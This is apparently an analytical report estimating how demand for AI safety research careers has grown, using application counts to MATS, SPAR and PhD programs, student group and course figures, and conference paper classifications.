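Applications to MATS and SPAR represent between 2,400 and 4,603 people. The total is 2,400 if every MATS applicant also applied to SPAR, and 4,603 if nobody applied to both.

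It isn't believable that none of MATS's applicants also applied to SPAR, or that all of them did. The programs look for similar people, SPAR is a natural backup for someone hoping to get into MATS, and SPAR tells people to apply widely within its own list. But many SPAR applicants have jobs or classes that they couldn't leave for a full-time program. For every 10% of MATS applicants who also applied to SPAR, the combined total falls by about 220 people. If the overlap was between a quarter and a half, the two programs drew about 3,500 to 4,050 people, but that is only a guess.

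A short survey could narrow the range from 2,203 people to about 200. If MATS had asked 400 randomly chosen applicants whether they were also applying to SPAR, and 30% had said yes, the 95% margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points, or 100 people either way. Asking every applicant on the form which other programs they were applying to that season would be better still.

The programs could also compare their applicant lists directly, using a scrambled version of each email address so that neither side saw the other's names. This would miss people who gave each program a different address, but there are probably not many of them.

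In 2026, a number of organizations in the US were trying out Talent Commons, Kairos's shared database of program participants and job applicants. People can see their own profiles and opt out, so it won't cover everyone. Kairos hopes to use the database to build a single application system for research programs. This would make it easy to count individual applicants, but it would also make applying to ten programs barely harder than applying to one. The number of applications would then be an even worse measure of how many people are applying than it is now.

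The data are poor, but some of the growth at SPAR must have come from new people. Even if nobody applied to both programs in January and all 4,603 January applicants applied to SPAR in August, about 1,400 of SPAR's August applicants would have been people who had tried neither program in January. Far fewer than 4,603 people will have come back, so the number of new people was probably much larger.

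Repeat applicants can't explain the jump either. SPAR turned down about 2,000 people in the spring. On its advice page, it encourages people to try again, since each round has different mentors. If all 2,000 had returned, they would have made up a third of August's applicants, and the other 4,000 would still have outnumbered the whole spring pool.

The new applicants may have already applied to other programs, though. Someone who applied to ERA and Pivotal in the spring and SPAR in August is new to SPAR but not to the field. Only a count of individuals across all the main programs could distinguish these applicants from people who had never applied anywhere.

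### When applying gets easier

A commenter on Pivotal's post was already sending as many applications as they had energy for, so if they had skipped one, they would have filled out another instead. Someone like that would submit more applications if the forms were shorter.

*Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?* estimated that Pivotal's application took most applicants two to four hours. For summer 2026, Pivotal cut the main form to under an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor. In 12 hours, a person could complete three to six applications of the old length, or eight of the new length with one mentor each. If other programs shortened their forms similarly, total applications could rise by a third or more without any new applicants.

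AI writing tools reduce the effort further, and should do so most for programs like SPAR, where essays took up nearly all of yeedrag's nine hours. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, based on interviews with 18 experienced professionals and 7 people involved in hiring, reports that AI-generated applications are a growing problem. One recruiter met candidates who couldn't discuss the experience on their own résumés, and another organization received 670 applications for a single job. Those accounts concern jobs, but Brinton also saw applications written by language models at the Lateral Workshop, where they consistently did worse.

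None of these sources gives the share of applications that AI wrote, so its contribution to the growth is unknown. AI writing is unlikely to explain most of the jump at SPAR. Chatbots could already write a passable application essay in January 2026, when SPAR received 2,400 applications, so their use among applicants would have had to spread very quickly between then and August. AI could still explain part of the increase, especially by helping people who would otherwise have given up halfway through the form.

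Programs have also put more work into finding applicants. The 2025 job ad was for someone to recruit people to SPAR through emails, Slack, advertisements, referrals and partnerships, and Kairos grew from three staff to 12 during 2026. Pivotal pays $1,000 to anyone who recommends a person it then accepts. Advertising can raise the number of applications by creating interest or by reaching people who were already interested but hadn't heard of a program, and only the first is growth in demand. Kairos could help separate the two by publishing how applicants in each round first heard about SPAR, along with what it spent on advertising.

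### Whether the extra applicants were any good

According to Kairos, many more of the applications now seem to be of lower quality, and the number of good ones has also risen, but more slowly. That would mean SPAR had more good applicants in August than in January, but fewer than 2.5 times as many. If, for example, a third of the January applicants were good, SPAR had 800 good applicants in January and between 800 and 2,000 in August.

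This is an impression from an organization that was recruiting staff and announcing an expansion in the same post. Still, Kairos had no obvious reason to volunteer that the average application had got worse. It also acted on its view that many applicants were strong, planning six in-person workshops of about 30 people each between June and November. It said the number of highly qualified applicants had made the faster pace necessary. The acceptance figures are less useful as a check, because SPAR's mentors choose their own participants and often have more strong candidates than places.

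SPAR could publish how many people were shortlisted by at least one mentor in each of its two 2026 rounds, as MATS did with its ranked applicants. It would also need to give the number of projects, because more mentors would mean more chances to be shortlisted.

An application can also be called "low quality" because the applicant wanted something other than what the program offers. BlueDot Impact used a language model and spot checks to sort its rejected applications from June 2024, and found that 35% came from people who had misunderstood what the course was about. In its invented examples, an engineer who wants a clothing company's recommendation system to be robust and unbiased is a poor fit, and a data scientist who wants to remove bias from credit models is a moderate fit. Both want to work on AI safety under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition.

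The Lateral Workshop's organizers interviewed nearly everyone who could clearly explain the field's priorities, and most of the people they turned down could not do so. As AI safety becomes better known, more applicants will probably come from outside the community that set those priorities. Some will be weak candidates by any standard, but a program focused on catastrophic risk may also record capable people as low-quality applicants because they care more about present harms.

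## Student groups and university courses

Some applicants to the research programs SPAR and MATS first heard about AI safety from a student group at their university. Student groups meet students earlier than research programs do, so they should notice new interest sooner. Much of that interest never leads to research. The groups at Georgia Tech and the University of British Columbia received about 440 applications in total for their introductory programs, counting one academic year for each group. Together, they know of just over 20 members who went on to work or train in the field.

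### What a group does

Most groups center on an introductory reading program, which they usually call a fellowship, although participants do no research in it. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) describes an eight-week version at MIT, in which small sections meet weekly with a teaching assistant to discuss trends in AI capabilities, ways that training can give a system the wrong goals, and AI policy. Participants have no work between meetings. UBC's sessions have an hour of silent reading and an hour of discussion, with a free dinner, according to Lucy and Josh in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*.

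Students who want more can join a group that reads research papers, work through coding exercises, or help with a research project. Some also travel to workshops. *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, from the Harvard student group AISST, describes joint workshops with MAIA where newcomers met researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research.

Organizers then steer the most interested members toward outside programs. The leaders of the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative hold about four one-to-one meetings a week with new people. One student met two organizers to talk about research, stayed in touch, and is now on a MATS extension. The group has also had participants read SPAR's list of projects, choose mentors and propose their own ideas.

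Group sign-ups overlap with the application counts in the previous two sections. A new group can also increase applications to SPAR just by telling interested students about it.

### Applications at Georgia Tech, UBC and Yale

Georgia Tech's group runs a technical program and a policy program each term. Khire, yix and colleagues give unusually full figures for both in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*. UBC's group was in its first year in 2024–25.

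| Program | Term | Applications | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia Tech, technical | Fall 2025 | 150 | about 58 |
| Georgia Tech, policy | Fall 2025 | 94 | about 22 |
| Georgia Tech, technical | Spring 2026 | 88 | 68 |
| Georgia Tech, policy | Spring 2026 | 27 | 21 |
| UBC, technical | Fall 2024 | 58 | 32 |
| UBC, technical | Early 2025 | 26 | – |

Applications fell by a little over half between fall and spring at both universities, probably because students join clubs at the start of the academic year. Comparing different terms would be misleading, as it would be for MATS's summer and winter rounds. Georgia Tech's acceptance rate rose from 33% to 77%, mostly because fewer students applied; the group admitted similar numbers in the two terms (80 and 89).

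Georgia Tech's technical program received over 160 applications in 2024–25 and 238 in 2025–26, an increase of less than 50%. Applications to the technical and policy programs totaled 359 in 2025–26, but comparing that total with the earlier figure would exaggerate the growth because the earlier figure covers only the technical program.

About a fifth of the 359 applications came from people who weren't students. Students sent 206 of the 238 technical applications. If all the applicants in 2024–25 were students, student applications to the technical program grew by a factor of less than 1.3. It isn't clear how many people applied to both programs or reapplied in the spring after a rejection.

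At Yale, interest in three AI clubs had surged by fall 2025, according to Yale Daily News' *AI student groups grow amid debates spanning clubs and classrooms*. One of them, Yale Artificial Intelligence Alignment, which focuses on long-term risks, admitted 25 students to its introductory program after "far more" applied, though the newspaper didn't report how many. Low acceptance rates at student groups are also partly the organizers' choice. In a vote at a workshop for organizers, 9 favored accepting fewer than half of the applicants to introductory programs, and 2 were against.

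Membership in student groups can change quickly for reasons other than demand. Yale's general AI club had about five members left at the end of one academic year. By the fall it had 100 active members and about 400 people on its mailing list, because new leaders had reorganized it over the summer.

The topics a group covers also affect its sign-ups. UBC's group covered bias, misinformation and deepfakes as well as extinction, and most of its members cared mainly about present-day harms. The founders had wanted to emphasize catastrophic risks, which led to a "tug-of-war" with members. Under a narrow definition of AI safety, many of UBC's sign-ups wouldn't count as demand for it.

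### From signing up to doing research

In 2025–26, half of the technical participants in Georgia Tech's introductory program dropped out, as did 15% of the policy participants. At those rates, about 100 of the 169 people accepted would have finished, or fewer if some never started.

Most participants don't stay involved afterwards. Georgia Tech's organizers estimated in 2025 that fewer than 20% became engaged members, which is about 25 people at most, since the program had 16 cohorts of six to eight that year. But over 90% of the group's organizers and engaged members had come through the program.

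Georgia Tech's attempts to move people on to research lost most of them as well:

- About 40 people joined groups that worked through ARENA, a curriculum for alignment research engineers. Two of them still work with the Georgia Tech group.
- The organizers set up six research projects and expect two to produce something publishable. Participants and organizers mostly blamed a lack of time.
- Some participants spent a week or two developing follow-ups to SPAR projects. None continued independently.

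UBC had similar trouble. Nobody completed an optional project over the midterm break, and two people came to a one-day project event. Lucy and Josh accept that the event was badly timed, in the week before final exams, and that it had no mentors.

In 2025–26, which Khire and colleagues call an outlier year, more than 15 members of the Georgia Tech group got paid fellowships or full-time jobs. Their number equals about 4% of the year's 359 applications, but this isn't a conversion rate, because one of them was already helping to run the group in 2024–25 and most of the newcomers had barely had time to apply anywhere. Some of the placements were outside research, such as one in Georgia's House of Representatives.

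UBC tried to measure whether its program changed people's career plans. Participants anonymously rated how strongly they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average rose from 3.41 in the first session (22 responses) to 3.69 in the last (16 responses). The median stayed at 3.5.

Even that small rise may not reflect any change of plans. Suppose the 16 people at the end had all answered at the start too. The scores then add up as follows:

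22 × 3.41 ≈ 75 at the start

16 × 3.69 ≈ 59 at the end

The difference is 16 points. If the six people who didn't answer the second time had averaged about 2.7 in the first session, the average of the other 16 didn't change. This is quite plausible, because people with little interest in such a career seem the most likely to stop coming.

About seven of the roughly 50 people who took part in the UBC group's programs now work in AI safety. That is a respectable number, but Josh had expected more. He had hoped that students thought so little about their careers that strong arguments about AI risk would be enough to redirect many of them. He and Lucy guess that the group influenced at least some of the seven.

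Sign-ups are therefore a very poor estimate of how many students want research careers. The number of placements undercounts them, because it leaves out people who want such a career but can't get one yet. UBC's participants noticed early on that paid positions were scarce, and some faced financial or family pressure to choose more secure work. A second-year undergraduate may be serious about research and still be years from a job. A better measure would be how many people finish an introductory program and then apply to an outside research program.

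Sign-ups could still be useful for tracking growth if a steady share of people went on to research, but I doubt the share is steady. Georgia Tech's organizers say they got better members in 2025–26, and they recommend giving promising people far more personal attention. If that attention helped, placements could rise without any change in demand. The organizers also observed that almost everyone likely to stay in the field had shown an interest early. The number of such people on a campus may change much less than the number who sign up.

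Even among people who reach a research program, few are known to have taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations. Kairos identified about 80 people who had done so after joining one of its programs. That is under a tenth of participants so far, since SPAR alone had supported over 800 people by fall 2025 and accepted hundreds more in 2026. Kairos calls its estimate conservative, and many recent participants are still at university.

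### How many groups there are

Kairos' Pathfinder program gives student organizers funding and mentors. It grew from 15 organizers a semester to over 100 in about two years. In fall 2025 it had 65 organizers at 51 universities in 11 countries, according to Kairos' *Accelerating AI safety talent at scale*.

Some of this growth came from a change of funder. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, used to fund AI safety group organizers directly. In July 2025, *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) announced that Open Philanthropy was handing this job to Kairos. Pathfinder replaced both the foundation's program and an earlier mentoring program at Kairos. An organizer previously funded by Open Philanthropy could therefore count as growth in Pathfinder's figures, even if nothing had changed on campus.

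Organizers also outnumber groups. Kairos asks organizers to apply individually and recommends that all of a group's main organizers apply. At the fall 2025 ratio, 100 organizers would represent about 80 universities.

No one seems to have published a count of groups by year. Organizers put the worldwide total at about 70 around 2024, up from nearly zero a few years earlier. Kairos says it had incubated more than 40 groups by fall 2025, but that number includes any that have since closed. The two figures can't be added because some groups may be in both.

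The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which looks for students to start AI safety groups, found groups at only 37 of the top 100 US universities. *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (Chin and Rodskog, 2026) lists 36 priority schools, including Duke, Johns Hopkins and New York University. About 200,000 students attend top 30 universities that have no group.

UBC's experience suggests that these gaps often exist because nobody has tried to start a group, rather than because few students are interested. UBC has more than 60,000 students, but it had no visible AI safety community until two of them met organizers from other universities at a workshop in May 2024. The founders hoped to get one to three students excited about the subject, and over 50 people came to their launch event.

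Funders strongly influence how many groups exist. Kairos's Pathfinder program pays for expenses such as computing, speaker events and pizza, and graduate students can apply for a stipend. One organizer believes their group wouldn't exist without the program. Encouragement from the Seeding Initiative, which Kairos also funds, led a student to try to restart a group at the University of Pennsylvania in summer 2026. Kairos now has $50 million for two years from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and plans to seed more groups at top universities. The number of groups will probably rise in 2027 even if student interest stays flat.

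Turnout is better evidence of interest than the number of groups, because money and a good organizer can't attract students who don't care about the subject. But groups, like fellowships, are probably more likely to publish their figures when things have gone well, and a group that declines after its founders graduate may have nobody left to write about it. UBC's founders were frank about their disappointments, but they were still describing a year that had exceeded most of their expectations. So the average group probably attracts fewer people than Georgia Tech's or UBC's.

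### University courses

A course for credit requires more of students than a reading group does, and universities record who enrolls. Harvard first taught a course on AI safety, CS 2881r, in fall 2025. The official course evaluation lists 65 enrolled students (Harvard, 2025), while the teaching staff counted about 70.

Those numbers are a poor measure of demand, because Boaz Barak, the professor, capped the class. To apply for a seat, students at Harvard and MIT had to complete a "homework zero" over the summer, Barak wrote in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*. They had to reproduce a version of emergent misalignment, a result in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly much more widely. According to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, 274 people filled in a form to express interest, about four for every seat. The number who submitted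 the homework would be a much better measure, but the course staff don't appear to have published it.

About half the class were experienced undergraduates. The rest were graduate students, of whom perhaps a fifth (only about seven students) were pursuing PhDs. Some students may also have enrolled for practical reasons, since 14 ticked a degree requirement as a reason.

The evaluation included a question on whether the course had affected students' plans for future study or work. Of the 32 who answered, 18 chose "very much so" or "quite a bit", and one chose "not at all". This isn't directly comparable with UBC's much weaker result, because UBC asked about the same intention twice, while Harvard asked students afterwards to judge the course's effect. Half the class didn't answer. The question also didn't cover which way their plans had changed, so a student who had decided against AI safety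 could have chosen "very much so". In written comments, one student reported a stronger desire to work in AI safety research, and another said that the course hadn't inspired an entire change of research interests.

There is less data to compare from other universities. Stanford's introductory course, CS 120, allowed auditors in fall 2024 but asked them to get in touch first so that the class wouldn't outgrow its room (Stanford, 2024). *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes a seven-week course in Japan that enrolled 35 students in 2024. It covered bias and chatbots' factual errors as well as alignment, and involved no programming, so it probably suited a wider range of students than Harvard's.

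Tan and colleagues also list courses at Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, where students run the class themselves. More recent examples include UCSB's *AI Alignment* (2026) and UMass Amherst's *Computer Science 690S* (2026). Enrollment figures for these courses don't seem to be public. Courses also need instructors, and student organizers at UBC and Georgia Tech complained about a lack of faculty working on AI safety. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving has offered possible help with administrative costs to universities that want to run a version of Harvard's course.

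General AI courses can be much bigger than safety courses. In spring 2026, about 500 students were taking CS 153, a Stanford course on frontier AI systems, and others were lining up to get in, according to The Stanford Daily's *500 and counting*. The course was more than seven times the size of Harvard's safety class, but the two universities chose very different limits. Barak's interest form drew 274 people, all of whom could have enrolled if he had offered 500 seats and dropped the homework.

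Geller (2026) reported in *As frontier models go rogue, colleges beef up AI cybersecurity education* that student interest in AI safety was "surging" by October 2026 and that colleges were rushing to respond. The new classes and certificates the article describes mostly prepare people to protect the AI systems of businesses and governments. Some students who take them may be planning careers in corporate security, so counts of AI safety enrollments could overstate demand for research positions.

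## PhD applications that name AI safety

No computer science department appears to have published the number of PhD applicants who name AI safety. A rise in that number would be good evidence that demand has grown, because applicants are offering to spend three to six years on research. There is also no public dataset of statements of purpose, the essays in which applicants to American programs describe their research experience and interests. The few application counts that exist come from specialized funders and don't go back far enough to show growth.

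In *Is interest in alignment worth mentioning for grad school applications?*, a forum post probably from late 2022, a European applying to Stanford guessed that at least dozens of students, and perhaps hundreds, were applying to its graduate programs to work on alignment. The applicant had no admissions figures and based this guess on recent outreach by effective altruism, a movement that promotes AI safety as a career.

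### Doctoral centers and funders

The University of York's SAINTS, a doctoral center for safe AI, began taking applications in December 2023. The university's *Applications now open for PhD in Safe AI* (2023) described it as the UK's only multidisciplinary PhD program focused solely on AI safety. SAINTS takes about 12 students a year and plans to take 60 in all, according to the university's *SAINTS CDT* page, which doesn't give the number of applicants.

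In its 2024–25 survey, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds SAINTS, asked its AI doctoral centers for their total applications, broken down by sex, age and ethnicity but not by research topic. For most centers, the total wouldn't show how many applicants wanted to study safety. It would for SAINTS, because everyone who applies there wants a PhD in safe AI, but UKRI doesn't appear to have published figures for individual centers.

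Even York's answer might be misleading. UKRI asks about "formal applications", but York's candidates submit what the university calls a formal application only after it has offered them a place. If York took the question literally, it would report about a dozen applications a year, no matter how many people had applied.

Even a correct total would be hard to compare with totals from other programs or other years. SAINTS accepts people from law, philosophy and sociology as well as computer science. It doesn't ask for a supervisor or a research proposal at the first stage, so applying takes less work than usual. The stipend has also risen, from a minimum of £19,237 a year in an earlier round to £20,780 later, according to the University of York's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)* page. WeAreDevelopers' copy of a more recent ad, *UKRI funded PhD in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, lists £21,000 to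 £31,000. An extra £10,000 a year could attract applicants whose interest in safety had not grown.

Other "safe AI" programs have little to do with alignment. The *PhD programme* of the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI, at King's College London and Imperial College London, focuses on symbolic AI, in which programs reason with explicit rules that people can read and check. King's has since built on it with a broader program that also covers AI's effects on society.

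The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems and people, has published one of the few first-hand application counts. It received 177 applications for its first PhD fellowships and chose 16 people, according to its *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. At least 12 of the 16 were already doing PhDs, and one of them, Rachel Freedman, had got into Berkeley by July 2020. The applicants therefore probably include many people who had chosen their field years earlier, and there was no previous round to compare the count with.

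### Why mentions can rise without new interest

Applicants have had reasons to say little about safety. In *Careers in Beneficial AI Research* (2020), Gleave, then a PhD candidate at Berkeley who had helped with admissions, advised them to spend two or three sentences on the social impact of their work and then stick to technical topics. Gleave warned that applicants might insult a reader by implying that the reader's field was unimportant, and suggested that they try to appeal to both Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor worried about advanced AI.

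The Stanford applicant got similar advice. One commenter thought that talk of extinction would put off most potential supervisors and suggested naming a specific technical problem, such as interpretability. Another recommended mentioning alignment only where the faculty worked on it. A third had mentioned Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in a statement and still got into some respectable programs, but didn't consider that strong evidence.

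Professors were already becoming more receptive to AI safety in 2022. Marius Hobbhahn, a PhD student, reported in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (October 2022) that the academics seemed increasingly open to arguments about the risks. In 2023, a PhD student at the University of Amsterdam wrote in *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* that one faculty member there wanted to design a course covering AI existential safety and four others had started reading about it. As mentioning AI safety in an application became less risky, more applicants could have done so even if no more of them cared about it. Some may now overstate their interest because they think it will help them get in.

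Applicants also tailor their statements to different supervisors. PEARLS Lab, at the University of California San Diego, tells applicants that the most important part of a statement is the end, where they explain why they want to join that lab over all others. The same student might therefore write about alignment when applying to Berkeley and about reinforcement learning when applying to a university with no safety researchers. A department that hires a safety researcher will probably receive more statements about safety, some of them from people who would have applied anyway.

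The term has also come to cover ordinary work on language models. Abhinav Rao, who published an annotated *Statement of purpose* online, includes jailbreaking in his AI safety experience there. Jailbreaking means tricking a chatbot into giving answers that its developers tried to block. Such work is safety research, but it doesn't show whether an applicant is worried about catastrophe. A commenter on the Amsterdam post expected most academic safety research to deal with near-term problems like this, because PhD students and their supervisors need publishable results.

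### Comparing mentions with all applications

The number of PhD applications that name AI safety can rise because more people are applying to study machine learning. ELLIS, a European network of machine learning researchers, received 2,111 completed applications for its 2025–26 PhD cohort, 43% more than the year before. If the share of applicants who named safety had stayed constant, the number who named it would also have risen by 43%.

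The total depends on whether it includes everyone who expressed interest or only those who completed an application. ELLIS's *Guidelines for the PhD Admission Process* reports more than 3,100 interested candidates for the 2025–26 round, about the same as the roughly 3,200 registrations in the previous round. Completed applications rose 43% because about two-thirds of candidates finished theirs, up from a little under half.

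In an invented example, a department receives 1,000 machine learning applications in 2019 and 3,000 in 2026. In both years, a tenth of the applicants want to work on safety. The last column shows what would happen if the applicants interested in safety also became twice as likely to say so.

| | 2019 | 2026 | 2026, with more openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning applications | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
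| Applicants who want to work on safety | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Share of them who say so | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Statements that name safety | 30 | 90 | 180 |
| Share of all statements | 3% | 3% | 6% |

In the middle column, mentions of safety have tripled but still come from a tenth of all applicants. Three times as many people want to work on safety, but there is no sign that it has become more popular relative to the rest of machine learning. In the last column, the share doubles too, although nobody's interests have changed.

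### Funding, supervisors and papers as substitutes

One alternative is to look at PhD funding reserved for safety. The best-known example is the Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. It pays tuition for five years and a $40,000 annual stipend at universities in the US, UK and Canada. It excludes work on racial bias or car crashes unless that work is part of a plan to reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe. Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* lists eight fellows in the class of 2022, three in 2023, two in 2024 and two in 2025.

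Those classes shrank while applications to MATS were growing quickly, so their size is a poor measure of demand. The institute doesn't appear to publish the number of applicants.

Even that number would be hard to interpret. The institute pays shortlisted candidates' application fees for up to five PhD programs, which is a reason to apply. But fellows must also promise to donate half their pay if they join a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind within two years of finishing, which would deter people hoping to do safety research there. The institute isn't taking applications in fall 2026 while it reconsiders the program, so a drop to zero that year won't reflect a change in student demand.

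A count of willing supervisors would show roughly how many AI safety PhD students universities could take. *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety*, an undated and partly outdated list from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, has 58 names, including 11 under interpretability and 13 under truthful and honest AI. If each supervisor took one new safety student a year, there would be 58 places, fewer than half of the 126 offers MATS made for summer 2026. As with mentors at MATS, more supervisors may also attract more applicants. But a longer list might only mean that more professors had become interested or that 80,000 Hours had searched more thoroughly.

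Conference papers provide the best long-run data. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers accepted by ten AI conferences, based on their titles and abstracts. They counted a paper as safety research if a main goal was to align, interpret or secure highly capable AI systems.

| Year | All papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
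| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The number of safety papers grew 38-fold between 2020 and 2025. The total number of papers in the field nearly tripled, so safety papers' share of the total grew 13-fold. Most of the growth remains after accounting for the size of the field, unlike in the hypothetical department.

Silva and Oduro tested the classification by having a second model repeat the step that confirmed whether safety was a main goal. The two models agreed on 85% of papers, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. Where they disagreed, one of the researchers agreed with the original model in 29 of 34 cases. Errors on that scale couldn't produce a 13-fold rise unless they had become far more common over time.

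The definition of safety matters more. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) make up 72% of the safety papers. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers are about scheming, biological risks, tests for dangerous capabilities, or ways of controlling an AI that may be working against its developers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) classified papers from many of the same conferences but used a broader safety category that includes robustness and explainability, so anyone quoting the 6.4% should say whose definition it uses.

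Papers also provide little evidence about new students. Someone who read Hinton's warning in May 2023 and decided to do a PhD would usually have applied that December and started in the fall of 2024, too late to contribute as a PhD student to most of that year's conferences. But the number of safety papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024. Most of the people who wrote them must already have been doing research, as students, professors, company staff or fellows. The increase is evidence that established researchers took up the subject or began describing their work differently.

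### Competition from fellowships and jobs

Demand for PhDs might fall even as more people want to do safety research, because they no longer need a PhD to start. Anthropic tells applicants to its fellows program that they don't need one, and says that more than 35% of its past fellows have joined the company full-time. According to MATS, 80% of its alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security.

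Short fellowships also pay more than a PhD while they last. The summer 2026 stipend at MATS was $15,000 for 12 weeks, equivalent to $65,000 a year, compared with $40,000 for a Buterin PhD fellow. The gap in computing resources is larger. Anthropic gives each fellow about $15,000 worth of computing a month, while the Buterin fellowship includes a $10,000 fund that also covers travel and other research costs. A student who expects AI to change radically within a few years may also not want to spend five years in graduate school.

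A fellowship ends after a few months and doesn't guarantee a job. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a post aimed mostly at early-career safety researchers without competitive alternatives, argues that credentials still matter to many institutions, especially governments and other large organizations that can't judge technical ability. Anyone who wants to become a professor and run a safety lab also needs a PhD. Gleave added that much of a PhD's value comes from talking to other students, and that the top universities have professors across AI, so students can change topics after they arrive.

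Fellowships can also increase PhD applications. Gleave wrote that publications and recommendation letters largely determine who gets into a top program, and a good fellowship can provide both. At least two of the 16 Cooperative AI fellows had been through MATS. The post encouraging PhD applications also recommends that even people who don't currently favor a PhD apply as a fallback, so some of the resulting applications won't come from people committed to a PhD.

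It isn't clear which effect is larger. MATS could find out by asking fellows whether they turned down or postponed a PhD, then asking two years later whether they started one. Some people may do MATS and a PhD at the same time, since many MATS applicants are already at doctoral level.

### A study that would answer the question

Universities could learn much more from the applications they already hold. Several departments, some with well-known safety researchers and some without, would each draw a random sample of machine learning applications for every year from 2019 to 2026. The samples would have to include rejected applicants, because admissions committees choose who gets in and their tastes may have changed. Coders would then record four things about each statement:

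- whether the applicant gives catastrophic risk from AI as a motive;
- whether the proposed research is on alignment, interpretability, evaluations or technical governance;
- whether it is on present harms, such as bias or privacy;
- whether the applicant uses the words "AI safety" or "alignment" at all.

Keeping these separate would let readers apply a broad or narrow definition and would show whether the label had spread faster than the motive. Coders shouldn't know which year a statement comes from, although references to particular models will sometimes reveal it. A language model could do the first pass, as one did for Silva and Oduro's abstracts, with two people independently checking a sample.

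The study would measure the share of all machine learning applications in the sample that name safety. Using a share would account for changes in the popularity of machine learning itself, including any effect of falling computer science enrollment. About 1,000 statements a year across all the departments, or 8,000 in total, would be enough to detect a large change. If 3% of statements named safety in 2019 and 6% did in 2026, the 95% margins of error would be about 1.1 and 1.5 percentage points, so chance would be unlikely to explain the difference.

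The same student may apply to ten departments. Comparing scrambled email addresses would again reveal the duplicates, and sharing only totals would keep each statement in the department that received it. Results should also be reported separately for departments whose safety faculty stayed the same throughout, because a rise in mentions of AI safety there couldn't be due to new supervisors.

Application statements don't show how many applicants left out an interest in AI safety. To estimate this, departments could survey future applicants anonymously after admissions decisions, asking whether they wanted to work on safety and whether they had said so. It is too late to run that survey for 2019, but current and former PhD students could report whether they hid an interest when they applied. Their answers would depend on memory and exclude rejected applicants.

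Many American PhD application deadlines fall in December, so applicants in 2022 had little time to react to ChatGPT, which came out on 30 November. Comparing their applications with those from December 2023 would help date any increase in interest, but it couldn't separate the effects of that year's AI releases from those of its public warnings. If mentions of catastrophic risk as a motive rose more than mentions of "AI safety", and the increase appeared even in departments with no new safety faculty, it would be hard to dismiss as a change in what applicants thought they could safely write.

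## Whether newcomers would otherwise have entered mainstream machine learning

Some newcomers to AI safety would otherwise have gone into mainstream machine learning, but nobody knows how many. The most direct evidence is a survey of one MATS cohort. About 21% said that without MATS they would have been working at a tech company on something other than alignment, and up to 37% would have been doing alignment research anyway. Several programs report where their alumni went, but none seems to have published the same information about similar applicants it rejected.

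### Diversion and the cases that resemble it

A cause has diverted someone into AI safety research if they would otherwise be doing mainstream machine learning. The same person can be diverted by one cause and not by another. Suppose a student leaves mainstream machine learning because of Hinton's warning and then joins MATS. The student would probably still be in AI safety without MATS, but might not be without the warning.

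| Without the cause | With the cause | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream machine learning | AI safety | Diversion |
| AI safety | AI safety | Would have entered anyway |
| Physics, policy, ordinary software or another field | AI safety | Recruit from outside |
| Any field | A safety program, then mainstream machine learning | Pass-through |

Some people who would have entered AI safety anyway enter it sooner. A founder of Timaeus, a research organization, told MATS that something like Timaeus's research agenda would probably have existed without the program, but that the program sped it up by more than a year.

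Recruiting for AI safety can also lead people into mainstream machine learning from other fields. One commenter on Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) spent much of 2018 to 2020 helping the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, recruit at workshops. The participant the commenter most obviously influenced decided to work on AI safety, then left a job outside machine learning to help make OpenAI's systems more capable.

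Applicants' backgrounds are only a rough guide to whether they would otherwise have entered mainstream machine learning. Anthropic doesn't require its fellows to have machine learning experience, and successful fellows have come from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. Kairos has noticed more people leaving well-paid jobs in other industries to retrain. MATS publishes its applicants' level of education but apparently not what they studied. In summer 2026, 1,683 of its 2,203 applicants chose the empirical track, for which MATS assesses machine learning engineering among other skills, so most applicants presumably thought they could do that kind of work.

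A person's background doesn't show what career they would otherwise have chosen. AI companies hire physicists and mathematicians too, so a physicist who joins a safety program may have turned down a career in machine learning. A machine learning student may have chosen the subject in order to work on safety.

### What fellows said they would have done

Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, asked fellows at the start of the program what they would most likely have been doing that winter if MATS didn't exist. The most common answers were:

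- alignment research without a mentor (24%)
- a job at a tech company outside alignment (21%)
- alignment research with a mentor (13%)
- taking classes (13%)

If the 21% is a share of all 63 fellows, it represents about 13 people. Not all of them were headed for machine learning. One fellow expected to be a machine learning research engineer, but another expected a regular software development job. A third fellow would probably have looked for work as a research engineer at an AI company, but admitted that this might not have been realistic.

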